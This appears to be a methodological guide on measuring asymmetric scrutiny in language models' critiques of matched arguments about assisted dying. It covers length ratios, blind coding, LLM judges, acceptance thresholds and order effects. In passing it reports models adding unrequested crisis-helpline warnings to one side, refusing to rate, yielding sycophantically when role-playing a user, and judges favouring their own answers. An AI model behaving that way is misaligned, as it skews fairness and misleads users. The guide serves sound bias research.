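> Assisted dying is a sensitive subject on which many thoughtful people disagree. The researchers questioned a good number of patients, used the same questionnaire both times, and allowed six months for the law to take effect. Their conclusion follows from what they found, though a comparison group might have made the result even more persuasive. Readers will want to weigh the argument against their own values, and anyone affected by these issues should talk to a doctor or counsellor.

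About the study in which fear rose, it writes this:

> The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that the law caused the change. It counts only patients who lived long enough to answer twice. Even if the change in fear is real, it doesn't show which law is morally better.

The first critique, of the congenial argument, has 80 words and makes four points in the argument's favour and one objection. The second has 40 words and makes three objections and no favourable points. Measuring scrutiny by length would therefore overstate how much the congenial argument received. Both critiques mention the missing comparison group, but the first presents it as a possible improvement and the second as a reason to reject the causal claim. Severity is the only one of the six measures that captures this difference.

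### Comparing lengths within pairs

The most useful statistic for length is the mean log ratio. For each pair, the experimenter divides the word count of the critique of the uncongenial argument by that of the critique of the congenial one and takes the natural logarithm. A positive value means that the uncongenial argument received the longer critique.

| Pair | Words, uncongenial | Words, congenial | Ratio | Log ratio |
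|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 200 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 330 | 220 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 150 | 200 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 260 | 200 | 1.30 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 180 | 150 | 1.20 | 0.18 |

The mean log ratio is 0.15. Raising *e* to that power gives 1.16, so critiques of uncongenial arguments are typically 16% longer. The standard error is 0.12, and with only five pairs the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.84 to 1.60, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

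Length ratios are compared as logarithms because averaging the plain ratios gives a biased result. If one critique is twice as long as its partner and another is half as long, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests a 25% difference in length. The log ratios are 0.69 and −0.69, which average to 0.

With repeated runs, the experimenter should first average the log ratios for each pair and treat topics as the unit of analysis, as with ratings. One argument may also give readers more to write about. The experimenter can correct for this in the same way as before, by having reference readers write critiques and subtracting their log ratio for the pair from the model's. People write less than models, but this doesn't affect the correction if their critiques of both arguments are shorter by the same proportion.

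### What distorts the ratio

A wordy model causes little trouble if it lengthens all its critiques by the same proportion. Suppose its critiques of the two arguments in a pair would be 300 and 200 words long, a ratio of 1.5. Doubling both leaves the ratio unchanged. But if the model opens every answer with the same 100-word introduction, the lengths become 400 and 300, and the ratio falls to 1.33. Limiting the original critiques to 250 words would reduce the ratio to 1.25. The experimenter should therefore set no length target, leave plenty of room for the answer, and count introductions separately.

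Warnings can raise or lower the ratio. A model may add advice about crisis helplines whenever a text recommends assisted dying, regardless of how it rates the argument, which lengthens the critique of only one side. Removing the warnings before counting corrects for this. They should also be counted separately, since a reader may take a warning attached to only one argument as a sign that something is wrong with it.

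Refusals distort the length comparison more because they are so short. A 20-word refusal and a 400-word critique give a log ratio of 3.0 or −3.0. One such pair among 20 shifts the mean by 0.15, as much as the whole effect in the example. The experimenter should report refusals separately and leave those pairs out of the length comparison, although the remaining pairs may be unrepresentative. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied how political signals in a prompt change the stance of ten models' answers. When the prompt described the user, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating only 59% of the time, and it failed more often for users described as conservative.

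Longer visible reasoning about an uncongenial argument is evidence of unequal output, but only weak evidence that the model examined the argument more closely. Reasoning length seems closer than critique length to the time a person spends thinking, but some developers show only a summary of the reasoning, whose length depends on the summariser. Even complete reasoning can be a justification for a verdict the model would have reached anyway, as in the syllogism experiments, where the written steps defended whichever answer was more believable.

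### Hiding the conclusion from the coder

To measure content, someone has to sort the points in each critique, and that coder may also have views on assisted dying. *BiasScope* (2026), which looks for biases in models used as judges, describes a "fallacy-oversight bias", in which the judge focuses on whether the final conclusion is correct and overlooks fallacies in the reasoning. A coder with this bias who favours the permissive law might dismiss a serious objection to the argument for that law as a quibble.

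The best precaution is to hide which argument each point is about:

1. Split every critique into single points, each making one claim about the argument.
2. Mask the words that reveal the side, as when scoring flaw detection.
3. Mix the points from all the critiques in random order, because neighbouring points can give the side away.
4. Have the coder mark each point as refuting, supporting or neither, name the part of the argument it concerns, and rate the severity of any objection.
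5. Reassemble the critiques and count objections to the same fault in the same part only once.
6. Ask the coder to guess the side for a sample of points. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the masking has failed.

Masking works well for study-based arguments but poorly for purely moral ones. For example, the objection that "respect for a patient's wishes has limits" is obviously aimed at an argument for assisted dying, and removing the words that reveal this would leave nothing to code.

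In that case the experimenter can at least measure the coder's bias. One way is to take the critiques that can be masked, code each one with and without the masking, and compare the scores. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests models for favouritism between countries in international conflicts, did something similar and found that hiding the countries' names changed the judge's scores only slightly. Its judge also had to support each score with quotations from both responses. Another way is to insert the same objection into critiques of both arguments. For example, the objection "A single outcome can't settle which law is morally better" is equally serious for either study, so if the coder rates it 3 in one critique and 2 in the other, the difference comes from the coder.

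### When the coder is a model

Coding thousands of points by hand is slow, so most experimenters will use a language model as the coder, and it may share the bias they're trying to measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judge models overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades marks the wrong answer as right. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured familiar text and answers from related models. If the tested model and the coder both rate objections to the permissive law as weak, the coder will not mark a gentle critique of an argument for that law as lenient.

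A coder from a different developer is a sensible choice, but it may not help much because most models lean the same way on politics. Adding more coders also helps less than it seems to, because their errors are correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between judges' errors at 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models and at least 0.94 for juries of Qwen3 models. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent. By the design-effect formula, three judges with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 0.7 × 2) = 1.25 independent ones.

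The same study found that length biased stronger judges less, but still biased them. Its measure of verbosity bias, based on adding harmless padding to an answer, fell from 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. A coder with this bias might score a critique as more thorough just because it is long, and the content measure would then repeat the error in the length measure. Coding one point at a time largely prevents this.

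It is still worth checking how much a result depends on the judge, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did. Three models (Gemma 3 27B, Command A and Llama 4 Scout) scored the political stance of written answers on a five-point scale, and the main analysis used the median score. They then repeated the analysis with each judge alone, testing 20 effects per judge, one for each combination of ten models and two kinds of political signal. All 60 estimates were positive and significant, and on average they differed from the median-based estimates by only 0.09 points.

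Another result, how often a change of political vocabulary moved an answer from one side of the issue to the other, was much less stable. For the seven models with openly available weights, this happened in 9.8% of written pairs according to the judges' median, but individual judges' figures ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%. Small disagreements between judges tend to have little effect on an average, but they can change the count of answers that switch sides, because many answers lie close to the dividing line. For critiques, the average number or severity of objections is therefore a safer measure than the share that "reject" the argument.

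This check is limited because all three judges were also among the ten models under test, and judges with the same bias would agree with one another. Comparison with people is stronger evidence. On 200 answers from the open-weight models, the judges' median score correlated at .85 with the human raters' consensus and fell on the same side 80.5% of the time. However, the raters belonged to the research team. The human check also covers the easier cases, because it excluded the three closed models, about which the judges agreed less with one another.

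### Paired audits of open-ended answers

Researchers have audited pairs of long answers for unequal treatment, but they paired opposed topics, people or requests rather than critiques of matched arguments. A model may treat two politicians differently because the politicians differ, so these audits can't show whether a model criticises equally good arguments unequally. They are useful to a matched-pair experiment for their measures.

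Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an evaluation with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as arguing for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The evaluation separately counted refusals and answers that acknowledged the opposing view. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view in 46% of answers and Llama 4 in 31%. Anthropic concluded that comparing only the lengths of the answers would miss bias in word choice, such as more persuasive language for one side.

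Anthropic makes two of the six models and the grader, so it matters whether an outside grader agrees. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness grades, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because two graders who each call 90% of pairs even-handed would agree on 82% by chance. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that the two graders disagreed systematically. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex, or in which the two answers clearly differed in depth and evidence, and Claude marked these down. This disagreement matters for a study of critiques, because its coder has to notice differences in depth.

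A stricter audit gives a much less flattering picture. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, paired 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights, and asked models to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each was. A judge compared the two answers using a list of 38 techniques in seven categories. Several of these apply directly to critiques:

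- Asymmetric scepticism means demanding rigorous proof from one side and taking the other side's claims at face value.
- An unequal hedge rate means qualifying inconvenient facts heavily while stating convenient ones flatly.
- An unequal ratio of positive to negative points is the share of refuting points under another name.
- Undercutting by conjunction means making a point and then minimising it after a "but".

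None of the counts in the earlier table measures the last of these. "The sample is small, but the result is clear" and "The result is clear, but the sample is small" contain the same words and the same single objection, but the first plays down the flaw that the second emphasizes.

GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on this test of balanced rhetoric and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.3%, but Phan and colleagues found that both scored 90% on Anthropic's paired requests. A model can therefore look nearly fair or quite unfair depending on what the judge counts.

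Phan and colleagues then trained the small model Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding balanced framing and helpful answers. Its score for balanced rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The reward and the test used the same list of techniques, so some of the gain in balance may be specific to that list. But the model's score also rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's requests, which it had not trained on.

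The second score is called "helpfulness consistency", but it averages how helpful each answer is. A model that helped fully with every left-wing request and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, the same as a model that was half-helpful with every request. An average over all critiques would have the same defect, so the experimenter needs to measure the difference within each pair.

Three further models rescored the answers of the trained model and six leading models, and all four judges ranked the trained model first. They agreed less about the other six. On the average of the two measures, GPT-5.5 scored its own answers highest of the six, by 0.2 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored its own highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro also ranked DeepSeek first of the six, so this may not be favouritism, but small differences between models clearly depend on which model is judging.

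Instructions to be fair may not help much either. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7's prompts, its score for balance rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. In a matched-pair experiment, a similar instruction might equalise the critiques by making both vaguer.

Even with the same judge model, the scoring scheme can change the result. *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026) examines which side a model blames, excuses or takes seriously when it explains a conflict. One pair concerns a Black employee whom colleagues repeatedly interrupt in meetings and a White employee in the same position. Each of 32 such pairs also had a version that replaced the groups with descriptions of their roles and another that supplied evidence for or against an explanation. For GPT-5.1, comparing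 only the versions with group labels overstated how stable the asymmetry was in 12 of the 32 cases.

Han scored the same GPT-5.1 answers in three ways. Higher numbers mean a larger difference between the two sides.

| Scoring scheme | Group labels | Roles only | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older single score | 0.938 | 0.531 | 0.578 |
| Score based on listed features | 0.656 | 0.938 | 0.984 |
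| Direct comparison of the pair | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.516 |

Under the first scheme, the asymmetry is largest when the prompt names the groups, which suggests that the labels trigger it, but under the other two schemes it is smallest when the groups are named. When Han had a second person review 20 selected cases, the two readers broadly agreed on 8. They disagreed about the strength or nature of the asymmetry in 6, and in the other 6 the score did not capture what the readers saw in the text. Experimenters who code critiques should therefore choose the scheme before seeing the results and report whether a second reasonable scheme gives the same answer.

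## How strong an argument must be before it is accepted

Two critiques of equal length and severity can end in different verdicts. If neither study has a comparison group, a model might accept the one in which fear of dying fell, but accept the one in which fear rose only if a comparison group is added. It would then require a stronger argument for one conclusion than for the other.

According to *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002), people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they want to be true and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. They can usually answer yes to the first question because some supporting evidence is nearly always available, and no to the second because almost any evidence has a weakness.

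Ditto and Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, let people decide when they had seen enough evidence. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's summary of two of their experiments. In one, people judged a student by turning over cards with mostly unflattering information. People who liked the student kept turning cards, looking for something good to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. In the other, people put saliva on a test strip to find out whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour, and those who had learned that this meant they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result.

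Dawson and colleagues used a puzzle that requires people to look for counterexamples. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choices are E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people forget the 7, and usually only about 20% solve the puzzle.

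In the first study, 44 students learned whether they were high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. They then chose cards to test the claim that, in a group of monks and rabbis, everyone of one type had died early. When the claim was about the student's own type, 46% chose correctly, against 10% when it was about the other type. In the second study, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "All women are bad drivers". Of those testing a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% chose correctly, against 16% of everyone else. Students did no better with flattering stereotypes about their own group, so familiarity probably doesn't explain the difference.

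The students reasoned better about claims they wanted to reject. So if a model applies a stricter standard to uncongenial arguments, the mistake may be that its standard for congenial ones is too low. Dawson and colleagues add that people usually accept an unwelcome claim when the evidence is strong enough, so researchers can measure how strong it must be.

### What the threshold measures

The *acceptance threshold* is the argument strength at which an evaluator accepts the argument half the time. It differs from three other measures:

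- A strength rating records how good an argument seems. Two readers may both rate an argument 4 out of 7, and one may accept it while the other wants at least a 5.
- The criterion *c* records how ready a model is to report a flaw, but a model can report a flaw and accept the argument anyway.
- A change of belief records how far the reader moved. Someone almost certain that the permissive law is better may accept a study as good evidence against it and become only slightly less certain.

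The question has to be about the argument rather than its conclusion, because even an unbiased reader needs more evidence to accept an unlikely conclusion. Suppose a reader is 70% sure that the permissive law is better and accepts any conclusion that is more likely than not, and that each step up in argument strength multiplies the odds on the conclusion by 3.

1. The odds on the restrictive law start at 3 to 7, so an argument for it has to multiply them by 7/3. That takes ln(7/3) / ln 3 = 0.77 steps of evidence.
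2. The odds on the permissive law start at 7 to 3. The reader would go on accepting that conclusion until the evidence counted against it by the same 0.77 steps.
3. The thresholds are therefore 1.54 steps apart, although the reader has weighed all the evidence correctly.

An experimenter can instead ask the model whether the evidence would be good enough for a reader with no opinion on the issue. The model's own belief about assisted dying should then make no difference, as long as the text leaves no doubt that the researchers did what they report. If there is doubt, the model may reasonably distrust a study whose result surprises it.

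### Writing a ladder of arguments

Measuring a threshold requires several versions of each argument, from weak to strong. For the assisted-dying pair, the experimenter can vary the evidence and keep the moral principle the same. The versions below argue for the permissive law, ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Version | Evidence that legalisation reduced fear of dying |
|---|---|
| 1 | One doctor's impression that patients seem less afraid than before |
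| 2 | 40 patients who said, after the law changed, that their fear had fallen |
| 3 | 400 patients whose questionnaire scores fell after the law changed |
| 4 | As in 3, but scores stayed the same among younger patients in a region with no change in the law |
| 5 | As in 4, but the comparison patients had similar ages and illnesses |
| 6 | As in 5, with the same result in a second country |
| 7 | As in 5, with the same result in five countries |

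The ladder for the restrictive law uses the same methods but reverses the results. Purely moral arguments need a different kind of ladder, in which the weakest version might only assert a principle, the next might give a reason for it, and later versions might answer the most obvious objections. The stronger versions will be longer, so the experimenter should pad the weaker ones with detail that doesn't affect their strength.

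Reference readers then rate all 14 versions in random order. If they rate version 4 below version 3, the experimenter has to rewrite one of them. The steps between versions are also unlikely to be equal, so each version's strength should be its average rating from these readers rather than its position on the ladder.

The readers' ratings also put both sides on one scale. If readers rated every argument for the restrictive law 0.3 points higher than its partner, a model that favours the permissive law would be demanding 0.3 points more from the restrictive side than a comparison of version numbers would show.

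### Fitting the curve

The model reads each version in a fresh conversation and answers only "accept" or "reject". After perhaps 50 answers per version, the experimenter fits a logistic curve to the share of acceptances on each side:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*s* − *t*)))

Here *s* is the argument's strength, *t* is the acceptance threshold, and *k* is the slope, or how quickly acceptance rises with strength. When *s* equals *t*, the exponent is zero and the model accepts the argument half the time.

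Suppose the slope is 1.5 on both sides, and the threshold is 3.2 for congenial arguments and 4.6 for uncongenial ones. For arguments of strength 4:

1. The congenial argument is 0.8 above its threshold, so the model accepts it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × 0.8)) = 77%.
2. The uncongenial argument is 0.6 below its threshold, so the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(1.5 × 0.6)) = 29%.

| Strength | Congenial arguments accepted | Uncongenial arguments accepted |
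|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 14% | 2% |
| 3 | 43% | 8% |
| 4 | 77% | 29% |
| 5 | 94% | 65% |
| 6 | 99% | 89% |
| 7 | 100% | 97% |

The bias is 4.6 − 3.2 = 1.4 steps of quality. If the readers' ratings match the version numbers, the model accepts a congenial study with no comparison group about half the time. An uncongenial study needs a fairly well-matched comparison group to be accepted as often.

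The threshold gap is 1.4 steps whichever argument strengths the experimenter tests, but the gap in acceptance depends on the strength. It is 48 percentage points at strength 4 but only about 3 at strengths 1 and 7. An experiment with a single pair of very weak or very strong arguments could easily miss this bias.

In R, `glm(accepted ~ strength + side, family = binomial)` fits both curves with a common slope. If `side` is 1 for uncongenial arguments and 0 for congenial ones, its coefficient in the example is −2.1. Dividing this by the slope of 1.5 and changing the sign gives the distance between the curves, 1.4 steps. With 50 answers per version, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 1.7. As with ratings, the interval applies only to these arguments, and a claim about the model in general requires many topics.

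### When the slopes differ

A lower slope means that acceptance depends less on the quality of the argument. Suppose the congenial slope is 0.5 and the uncongenial slope is still 1.5. The model accepts 25% of congenial arguments at strength 1 and 87% at strength 7, so it often accepts bad ones and sometimes rejects excellent ones. Its acceptance of uncongenial arguments depends much more on their quality. Readers who ask "Can I believe this?" of congenial arguments and "Must I believe this?" of uncongenial ones might produce this pattern.

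When the slopes differ, one number no longer describes the bias. The thresholds are still 1.4 steps apart at 50% acceptance. At 25% acceptance, the uncongenial argument must be 2.9 steps stronger than the congenial one, and at 75% the two need almost exactly the same strength. Above a strength of 5.3, the model accepts uncongenial arguments more often than congenial ones. The experimenter should plot both curves and report the gap at several levels of acceptance.

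A curve can also look flat because the experimenter has pooled topics. If a model's threshold is 2 on half the topics and 5 on the others, the combined curve rises slowly even if each topic's curve is steep. Letting the threshold vary by topic in the analysis avoids this.

### Models that accept everything or nothing

If a model accepts every congenial argument, even one doctor's impression, its threshold is below the lowest step of the ladder and the curve can't locate it. The best solution is to write weaker versions, or stronger ones if the model rejects everything. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can report a limit on the gap. For example, if the congenial threshold is below 1 and the uncongenial one is 4.6, the gap is at least 3.6 steps. Dropping such topics would be a mistake, because some of them may have the largest bias.

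A model may also reject every version up to 3 and accept every version from 4 up. The fitted slope is then infinite, and the data show only that the threshold is between 3 and 4. Narrowing that range requires intermediate versions rather than more runs.

A model may accept every argument because it interprets "accept" as "find reasonable". Telling it that it can accept only half the arguments in a large collection may make it more selective. Refusals should be counted separately from rejections, because a model that won't take sides on assisted dying hasn't rejected the argument. If a model refuses 10% of the time regardless of argument strength, counting refusals as rejections would cap the acceptance curve at 90% and raise the estimated threshold.

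### Quality against agreement in human ratings

Experiments on people have compared the effect of an argument's quality with the effect of agreeing with it. The primary paper is Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role...*, published in *Cognition*. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes its three experiments.

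In the first experiment, Americans reported their beliefs about eight political claims and then rated arguments about them. Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, such as a comparison of gun homicide rates in the United States and 22 other rich countries. Bad arguments restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. A separate group of 49 people had compared the two kinds side by side to check that the good ones seemed better. Participants distinguished good arguments from bad ones, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their ratings roughly three times as much as its quality did. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, whether people reported their beliefs before or after rating the arguments.

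Some of the bad arguments in the third experiment were very close to matched pairs. They mixed evidence for and against the claim, and the left-wing and right-wing versions contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. People on each side still preferred the version that ended with their own conclusion. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split among 840 British adults who rated identical arguments about immigration.

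The figure of three depends on which arguments the experimenters chose. In a related experiment, reported in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) had 152 Americans rate 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. Good arguments used established points from the public debate. Inconsistent arguments put a point against the conclusion between two points in favour. Authority-based arguments relied on endorsements, such as President Biden's support for abortion rights.

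Moving from one end of the belief scale to the other changed ratings by 1.95 points. Good arguments scored 1.45 points higher than authority-based ones and 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones, so agreement mattered 1.3 times as much as the first difference in quality and 2.5 times as much as the second. A threshold gap in steps also depends on which differences in quality are used for comparison, so the experimenter should report what the steps contain along with the gap.

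Even the lower ratio is large, because it implies that the firmest opponents of a claim rate a good argument for it about half a point lower than its firmest supporters rate an appeal to authority.

Deans-Browne and colleagues found that agreement raised ratings by about the same amount for all three kinds of argument, which resembles a shift in threshold with no change in slope. However, Deans-Browne and Singmann got different results from two analyses in a 2023 conference abstract, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*. A linear model of the ratings showed no interaction between belief and quality, but when they split the ratings into two categories and used signal detection, people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad.

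In the table of acceptance rates, going from strength 4 to strength 5 raises acceptance by 17 percentage points for congenial arguments and 36 for uncongenial ones, although the two curves have the same slope on the logistic scale. Because the choice of scale can create an interaction like this, an experimenter should compare logistic slopes instead of raw percentages.

### Judging whether a reply changes a view

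Chen and colleagues measured acceptance in language models without a ladder. They used the online forum discussions in their August 2026 study to form 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models judged each reply separately, in two roles. In the first-person condition, the model played the poster and said whether the reply had changed its view. In the third-person condition, the model was an observer and predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

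The true positive rate is the share of successful replies that a model accepted, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuccessful replies that it accepted. The table gives both rates, calculated from the published error rates, for three models.

| Model and role | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, first person | 84% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, third person | 24% | 17% |
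| MiniMax-M2.5, first person | 57% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7, first person | 38% | 27% |

Acceptance rates vary widely, but sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell successful replies from unsuccessful ones, is between 0.2 and 0.35 in every row. Gemini's 84% comes from accepting nearly every reply, not from being good at recognising persuasive ones.

All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers than when playing the poster. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster faces the argument directly and tends to give in to it, as sycophantic models do with users. A model's threshold for accepting an argument therefore depends on its role, so it needs to judge both arguments in a pair from the same role.

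The change of role also did more than shift the threshold for acceptance. Acceptance fell by about 24 to 26 percentage points for replies that used reasoning or evidence, but by 14 to 20 for replies that relied only on emotion or credibility. Different starting rates don't explain this gap, since replies that used only reasoning began at 50.1% and those that combined emotion with credibility began at 49.1%. If the role had only moved one threshold on a common curve, acceptance of these two kinds should have fallen by about the same amount.

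These results don't show whether models apply a stricter standard to arguments against their own views, because Chen and colleagues didn't record those views. Whether a reply changed the poster's mind is also an imperfect measure of the reply's quality. An excellent reply might have failed because the poster had already considered its argument.

### Predictable changes of belief

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model's prior belief predicts how that belief will change. A Bayesian reader who expected the next piece of evidence to raise their confidence would have raised it already, so their expected change is zero, whatever their prior belief.

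The score is the slope in a regression of belief change on prior belief. A score of 0.1 means a model that starts 50 percentage points more confident in one claim than in another tends to move 5 points further towards the first. He and colleagues tested six models on forecasts, paper reviews and posts from the same forum that Chen and colleagues used. A separate model estimated the beliefs expressed at each stage of the reasoning. When the models reasoned step by step, scores were positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, and averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the forum posts.

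Random errors in measuring the prior belief would lower the score, since overestimating the prior makes the later change look too low. This makes the positive scores more convincing. But a model whose first answers were merely too cautious would also score above zero, because good reasoning would tend to move it further in the direction it already leaned.

The score doesn't measure how strong an argument must be before a model accepts it, because it doesn't take argument strength into account. Two models could both score 0.1, one because it accepts weak arguments for its own side and the other because it rejects strong arguments against its side. Telling them apart requires arguments of known strength on both sides. He et al. also studied changes during a model's own reasoning, so a positive score may reflect the arguments the model thought of rather than the standard it applied to them.

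## Effects of prompt wording and order of presentation

In the forum experiment, the same models accepted more replies when they played the poster than when they observed the discussion, although the replies were identical. Other parts of a prompt can also shift a model's judgement, including which argument comes first, what the question asks for, and any hint about who is asking, who wrote the argument or what verdict someone expects. These shifts do little harm if they affect both arguments equally, but a shift that favours a particular conclusion can look exactly like a bias in the model.

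### Together or in separate conversations

The experimenter can give the model each argument in a fresh conversation, as in the designs described so far, or put both in one prompt and ask it to compare them. Comparison is more sensitive. For example, the models that judged altered machine learning experiments spotted the sounder design more often when they saw both versions.

A side-by-side comparison can hide the bias that the experiment is meant to find. The two assisted-dying studies are worded almost identically, so a model that sees both can easily notice that any objection to one applies to the other. It may also guess what the experiment is testing. In ordinary use, a model grading essays sees one argument at a time, without a matching one to compare it with.

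Separate conversations avoid this, but the ratings are noisier because the model has nothing to compare each argument with. They should still provide the main measurement, with the joint prompt as a supplement. Suppose a model rates the two studies 5.5 and 3.5 in separate conversations but gives both 4.5 when they appear in the same prompt. The model can apply one standard to both studies, but it doesn't when it rates them separately.

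Showing the arguments one after the other in a single conversation is the worst arrangement, because the model may repeat its earlier objections for consistency or rate the second argument by contrast with the first.

### Correcting for order

When both arguments are in one prompt, the experimenter has to run the pair in both orders, because a model might choose argument P 70% of the time when P comes first and 50% of the time when P comes second.

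1. Its preference for P is the average, (70 + 50) / 2 = 60%.
2. The order effect is the difference, 70 − 50 = 20 percentage points.

An experimenter who used only the first order would report a clear preference for P, and one who used only the second would report none. Both the preference and the order effect should be reported, because a model that always picks whichever argument comes first has a preference of exactly 50% across the two orders, the same as an impartial model. Its order effect of 100 points shows that its choice didn't depend on what the arguments said.

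Averaging percentages works less well near 0% or 100%, where order can't shift the percentage much. If P wins 98% of the time when presented first and 70% when presented second, the plain average is 84%. Averaging the log odds and converting back gives 91%. In the first example, the two methods agree to within half a point. The simplest option is to report the result for each order alongside the average.

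Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, found several such effects in models that are now old. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 who had won debates from the website debate.org, and treated the audience's vote as the right answer. To study bias, they built a balanced set of debates in which each side spoke last equally often, and won equally often whether or not it spoke last.

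GPT-3.5 still favoured whoever spoke last. It named the side labelled Pro the winner in 389 of 642 cases (61%) when Pro ended the debate, and in 215 of 642 (33%) when Con did. The corrected preference for Pro was 47%, with an order effect of 27 points. In real debates the last speaker has an advantage because nobody can answer their final points. Neither argument in a matched pair replies to the other, so that advantage doesn't justify a preference for the last one.

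The labels for the two sides also affected the verdicts. The figures above come from prompts that called Pro "A" and Con "B". When the prompts called them "1" and "−1", GPT-3.5 named Pro the winner 37% of the time when Pro spoke last and 11% when Con did, an average of 24%, which is half Pro's share under the original labels. GPT-3.5 also favoured whichever side the instructions listed second as a possible answer. Experimenters should swap the order of the arguments, the order of the answer options and the labels independently.

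Order effects persist in recent models, and their direction isn't fixed. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated seven political science studies with JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. In one task, JEV chose which of two survey answers showed more knowledge of interest rates. In another, it chose which answer expressed more uncertainty about the American debt ceiling. Reversing the order of the answers changed JEV's choice in 8.8% of the interest rate pairs and 8.5% of the debt ceiling pairs. JEV leaned towards the answer shown second in the interest rate task but had almost no overall lean in the debt ceiling task.

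In the debt-ceiling task, most of the 8.5% was probably due to order, since JEV changed its choice only about 2% of the time when it received an identical request again. The task showed no overall lean because JEV favoured the first position in some pairs and the second in others, and these effects cancelled in the average.

GPT-6 Luna, which Denney and DiGiuseppe used for comparison, chose the first survey answer more often than human raters did. When asked which of two political parties was more right-wing, it chose the second party more often than expert placements implied. The party result is less certain because each pair appeared in only one order. Even so, an experimenter can't correct the results on one question by subtracting an order effect measured on another.

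Matched pairs are especially susceptible to order effects because the two arguments are designed to be about equally good. In the interest-rate task, reversing the order changed 37% of JEV's choices when it gave its chosen answer a probability below 0.5, which was possible because it could also declare a tie. Reversing the order changed almost none of the 12,103 choices that JEV made with a probability above 0.95. An unbiased model comparing two equally good arguments should give its choice a low probability, and order has the most influence on such choices.

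### What the question asks for

The prompts "find the flaws", "evaluate this argument" and "do you accept this?" give the model different tasks, though all three may look like requests for an assessment.

| Wording | What it asks of the model | Effect on the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| "Find the flaws" | To search for faults, on the assumption that there are some | Raises hits and false alarms for both arguments, and hides whether the model would have looked without being told |
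| "Evaluate this argument" | To decide for itself how much to criticise | Reveals unequal readiness to criticise, but also picks up habits of praise and politeness |
| "Do you accept this?" | To reach a verdict, possibly on the conclusion as well as the reasoning | Lets in the model's beliefs about the conclusion, which may justify unequal answers |

Suppose a model is asked to evaluate the assisted-dying studies, and it mentions the missing comparison group in 70% of uncongenial arguments and 40% of congenial ones. When it is asked to find the flaws, the rates rise to 95% and 90%. The gap falls from 30 points to 5, so the model can find the flaw in congenial arguments but often doesn't mention it unless asked to look for flaws. Part of the fall is a ceiling effect, though. On the *z* scale used for sensitivity, the gap falls from 0.78 to 0.36, so about half of it remains.

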